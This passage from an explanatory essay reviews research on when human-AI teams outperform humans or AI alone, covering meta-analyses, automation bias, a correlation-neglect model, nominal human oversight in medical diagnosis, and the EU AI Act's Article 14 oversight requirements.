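In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, *c* was 45.5% and *o* was 17.7% for very experienced radiologists, so they would improve on a product only if it was right less than about 72% of the time. For inexperienced radiologists, that threshold was about 49%. The experiment was small, and the radiologists might have treated a more accurate product differently.

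### Teams compared with the better of their members

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

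Judging whether the trust gap is justified requires comparing the team with the machine, which neither average does in every experiment. Dividing the results by who was better alone allows that comparison. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Where people were better, the team beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, and so beat the AI by more. On average, then, people had good reason to expect more from the team than from the machine only on tasks that humans did better than the AI.

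Two of the tasks show the contrast well because they had the same design and the AI was right 73% of the time on both. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. By the formula above, the people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they changed any of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

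The results also depended on the type of task. Human-machine teams did worse than their better member alone when choosing between fixed options (−0.27) and somewhat better when creating content such as text or images (+0.19). The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Decision support is the first type of task.

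These experiments are now an early baseline because AI has improved greatly since June 2023. It probably outperforms people alone on more tasks now, and human involvement lowered performance on such tasks. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital. The 0.64 may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish experiments in which AI helped people. They found no such signs for the comparison between the team and its better member working alone.

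Most of the experiments also scored performance with a single measure, such as overall accuracy, that counts all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, a person who prevents a few very harmful errors may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average. Suppose that, with the 90% classifier, all four of the doctor's corrections are tumours it missed, and all 4.5 of her own mistakes are healthy patients she sends for a biopsy. If missing a tumour is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, she prevents harm equal to 40 unnecessary biopsies and causes harm equal to 4.5. Patients would then be right to prefer the team, although it is slightly less accurate.

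### Why people overrule reliable machines

A 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues, *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*, examines the losses with highly reliable machines. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on that paper and the meta-analysis. Its main claim is that when an AI is more accurate than a person, its help improves the person's performance, but the two together often do worse than the AI alone. In one of its examples, an AI was right about 80% of the time in detecting lung cancer on CT scans, and experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time. Doctors who used the AI made worse diagnoses than the AI did alone.

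The article offers several explanations for this pattern. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and merely approving the machine's output feels wrong. They underestimate the machine's accuracy, even when they have seen the statistics, and they dismiss advice from an AI that they would accept from a person. These explanations are less well established than the pattern itself, which appears across many tasks, from baggage screening to sports betting.

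In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome*, researchers told some participants that a decision aid was 100% reliable, told others that it was 90% or 80% reliable, and told the rest nothing about its reliability. Only those who believed it was perfect followed it systematically. Their median score was 100%, and they took half as long as they would have otherwise. In all the other groups, the person and the aid together were less accurate than the aid alone. People who know that one suggestion in ten is wrong may feel obliged to look for it, although they would do better to accept all ten unless they can recognise the wrong one.

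These participants trusted their own judgement over the suggestions even though their judgement was significantly worse. This is the clearest case where a user's higher trust in the team would be unjustified. A doctor in the same position might sincerely report that her readings are more trustworthy than the classifier's marks, and the hospital's records could prove her wrong.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people did a signal detection task, distinguishing a signal from noise with or without a diagnostic aid. As the aid became more useful, they used it less efficiently. This is a weaker result than a team performing worse than its machine, because people's performance can still improve while they waste a growing share of the aid's benefit.

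Besides being too suspicious of the machine, people also fail to catch its errors. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether patients were heading for a medical emergency. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, their performance collapsed, even if they could see data that did not support its prediction. A person can therefore have both a low *c* and a high *o*, following the machine on cases it gets wrong and overruling it on cases it gets right.

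In-Mind describes one remedy, which is to let the machine decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a person. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 scans. It is confident about 80 of them and right on 78 of those, but right on only 12 of the other 20. If the doctor from the table reviews only the 20 uncertain scans, on average she corrects 3.2 of the eight errors and wrongly changes 0.6 of the 12 correct labels. The team's accuracy is then 92.6%, compared with 89.5% when she reviews everything. The gain depends on the classifier being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and the arrangement leaves most patients' scans unchecked by a doctor.

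Only three of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis had assigned parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. Across those three, the human and AI together did better than either alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In the meta-analysis, neither showing people the AI's confidence, which In-Mind also recommends, nor giving them explanations made a significant difference to performance.

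### When the person and the machine use the same evidence

Whether a doctor improves on a classifier also depends on how much information she has that the classifier lacks. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI that each have some of the available cues about a question with two possible answers. In a lung scan, the cues might include a spot's edge, its density and its growth since the last scan. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has.

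The person's cues and the machine's cues each add up to a score (a log-likelihood ratio), which is positive if the cues favour one answer and negative if they favour the other. The person weights the two scores, adds them, and picks the answer favoured by the sign of the total. With the best weights, the team is at least as accurate as either member alone.

In the model, people go wrong when they treat overlapping evidence as independent, an error called correlation neglect. If the doctor and the classifier both respond to a spot's jagged edge, a doctor who ignores the overlap counts the edge twice. She becomes too sure that the spot is a tumour and gives too little weight to what only she knows, such as the patient's recent pneumonia.

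A person who ignores the overlap entirely decides by the sign of *ℓ*<sub>H</sub> + *βℓ*<sub>A</sub>, where *ℓ*<sub>H</sub> is her score, *ℓ*<sub>A</sub> is the AI's score, and *β* is the weight she gives the AI's score. Kong and colleagues call *β* "trust", but it describes how she uses the AI's evidence, so it is closer to reliance than to an attitude.

Let *τ*<sub>H</sub> and *τ*<sub>A</sub> be the capabilities of the person and the AI. The accuracy of each alone is Φ(√(*τ*/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The person alone is best if *τ*<sub>A</sub> is below *τ*<sub>H</sub>(*β* + 2λ − 2)/*β*. The AI alone is best if *τ*<sub>A</sub> is above *τ*<sub>H</sub>[2*β* − 1 + √((2*β* − 1)² + 8*β*λ)]/(4*β*λ). The team is best between these limits. The table converts these limits into accuracies for a person who is right 76% of the time alone and gives the AI's score full weight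 (*β* = 1).

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | AI right less than 82% of the time | AI right more than 82% of the time |
| 90% | AI right less than 74% of the time | AI right 74% to 77% of the time | AI right more than 77% of the time |

When the person and the AI see nearly the same evidence, the team is more accurate than either alone only if the two are almost equally accurate. When the person alone is the most accurate, the team is still more accurate than the AI, so a patient would be right to trust the team more than the AI. But the patient would do better still with a doctor who never looked at the AI's output.

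Giving the AI's score less weight helps in some cases and harms in others. If *β* falls to 0.5 with 90% overlap, the AI stops harming the person's decisions once it is right 71% of the time, instead of 74%. With 50% overlap, the same fall means that the AI alone becomes more accurate than the team once it is right 80% of the time, instead of 82%, because the person makes less use of its new information. A campaign to increase doctors' reliance on AI could therefore improve one team's decisions and damage another's.

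Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The analysis used 2,199 answers from workers who first answered alone and then saw an AI's response. The workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with the AI. Those who worked with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone would have scored 88.4% (p = .002). With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the team scored 79.5% and the AI alone 78.7%, a difference that was not significant.

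GPT-4o made the workers far more accurate, but their final answers were still less accurate on average than GPT-4o's own. A worker who compared her final answers only with her unaided ones would have wrongly concluded that she should trust them more than GPT-4o's. Both AI models date from 2024, and the workers would probably fall further behind today's models.

These workers lost accuracy mostly by giving the AI's evidence about a quarter of the ideal weight, not by double-counting. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so the data are a poor test of the model's most surprising predictions. The workers followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule that followed it in about 92% would have raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. Kong and colleagues suggest this was because the workers could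 read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only the workers' confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question.

Combining human and AI answers can be very accurate when their errors overlap little and nobody has to decide whose answer to keep. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than medical professionals or AI alone, because the two made systematically different errors that cancelled out. Patients would have good reason to trust such a group more than its AI members. But pooling many opinions differs from letting one doctor accept or reject a suggestion, so this result does not show that an individual doctor with a classifier would do as well.

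### Nominal oversight and what else a person adds

The psychologist Markus Langer and colleagues argue in In-Mind that human oversight can increase trust without improving decisions. They ask readers to imagine an AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly, and to consider how often the doctors could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the errors are unrelated, a doctor who always prefers her own answer corrects 80% of the AI's errors but overturns 20% of its correct answers. Because the AI is right nine times as often as it is wrong, she would improve on its accuracy only if she overturned its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of its right ones. She overturns them at only four times the rate, so the team's accuracy falls to 80%.

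A doctor who approves everything does no such damage, but she adds no accuracy. Patients may still trust the diagnoses more because a doctor approved them. They may also assume that she can explain a result she doesn't understand, or change one she has no authority over. Langer and colleagues call the resulting trust unwarranted and warn that it could encourage wider use of AI that nobody is effectively checking. The shortlist experiments suggest that unwarranted trust can arise easily, since participants trusted the team more without knowing what the employee had done.

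Patients' higher trust in the team can be closer to the truth even when the doctor doesn't improve accuracy. For example, they might believe that a classifier is right 60% of the time and that a doctor with the classifier is right 90% of the time, when both are right 94% of the time. But the doctor's symbolic approval can still do harm, because patients who think the doctor is catching errors will see no reason to worry if the classifier deteriorates, and their trust will then be misplaced.

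Accuracy is only one of the things patients want. On Lee and See's definition, trust concerns whether someone will help a person achieve their goals, and a patient's goals may include understanding the diagnosis, being able to challenge it and having someone answer for mistakes. Langer and colleagues accept this, and criticise regulation for concentrating on preventing errors while neglecting transparency and the chance to contest a decision. A patient could reasonably trust the team more than an equally accurate machine if the doctor meets these other goals.

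Explanation, the chance to contest a diagnosis and accountability can each be real or nominal. A doctor gives a real explanation if she can say what the spot looks like, what else it might be and what a biopsy would settle, even if she can't say how the classifier reached its label. Repeating the label is only a nominal explanation. A chance to contest the diagnosis is worth something if the doctor has the time and authority to change it, and if the hospital's records show that objections sometimes succeed. Accountability requires that a named person or the hospital bears some consequence for a mistake, which a signature alone does not ensure.

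These benefits may reduce accuracy, and the loss tends to grow as machines improve. Many patients might accept the half-point loss with the 90% classifier to have a doctor who explains and listens, but fewer would accept a loss of 4.55 points with the 99% classifier. A hospital could reduce the loss by having the doctor explain every result but reconsider the label only when the classifier is unsure or the patient objects. Either way, a patient who values being able to object has a reason to trust the team, but no reason to think its diagnosis is more likely to be correct.

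### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of many of these systems. Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring and health care. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, designers must make it possible for people to oversee these systems effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

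As of December 2026, Article 14 is law, but its requirements do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. These products include medical devices, so a lung classifier would normally fall under the later date.

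Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged classifier without having to meet Article 14. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until late 2027, people will settle only in contracts whether a system's human fallback is real.

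The same paper interprets Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the machine, not just be present. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. On this reading of Article 14, a doctor who always confirmed the classifier's label might satisfy the law, but only if the doctor were able to change it. Patients would therefore be wrong to infer from a hospital's compliance that its doctors make the classifier more accurate.

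Article 14 also warns only about relying on a machine too much. Suppose training on automation bias makes the doctor from the table more sceptical, so that she corrects 50% of errors instead of 40% but overturns 8% of correct labels instead of 5%. The team's accuracy then rises from 78.5% to 79.4% with the 70% classifier but falls from 89.5% to 87.8% with the 90% classifier. The requirements to understand the system and interpret its output could counteract this if doctors learn when the system is reliable as well as when it fails.

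Langer and colleagues call the Act's approach to oversight "at best, empirically naïve", because it depends on people catching errors and little evidence shows that they do so reliably. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* likewise argues that the Act makes doubtful assumptions about human judgement and what overseers can know, but still regards oversight as a necessary safeguard. The two positions are compatible, since a person may be needed to prevent a rare disaster even if she adds nothing in ordinary cases. Article 14's stated aim is to reduce risk, and a team that prevents the worst errors could meet that aim even if it were less accurate overall.

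The article's strictest rule suits decisions in which one kind of error is much worse than the other. For remote biometric identification, which can pick a person out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker would wrongly confirm 40% of false matches, and their errors were unrelated, only 16% would get past both. If each would wrongly reject 5% of true matches, the team would lose almost 10% of those. Losing those true matches may be acceptable when a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to make the same mistake, so the second check will usually catch fewer false matches than it would if their errors were unrelated.

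To find out whether its oversight improves accuracy, a hospital would need to measure *a*, *c* and *o* on cases with a known outcome. This gets harder as the classifier improves, because errors become rarer. If a doctor corrects about 40% of errors, estimating that share to within ten percentage points takes roughly 92 errors. A classifier that is right 90% of the time makes that many in about 920 scans, and one that is right 99% of the time makes them in about 9,200. The hospital could shorten the test by planting errors, though doctors may find these easier or harder to spot than real ones.
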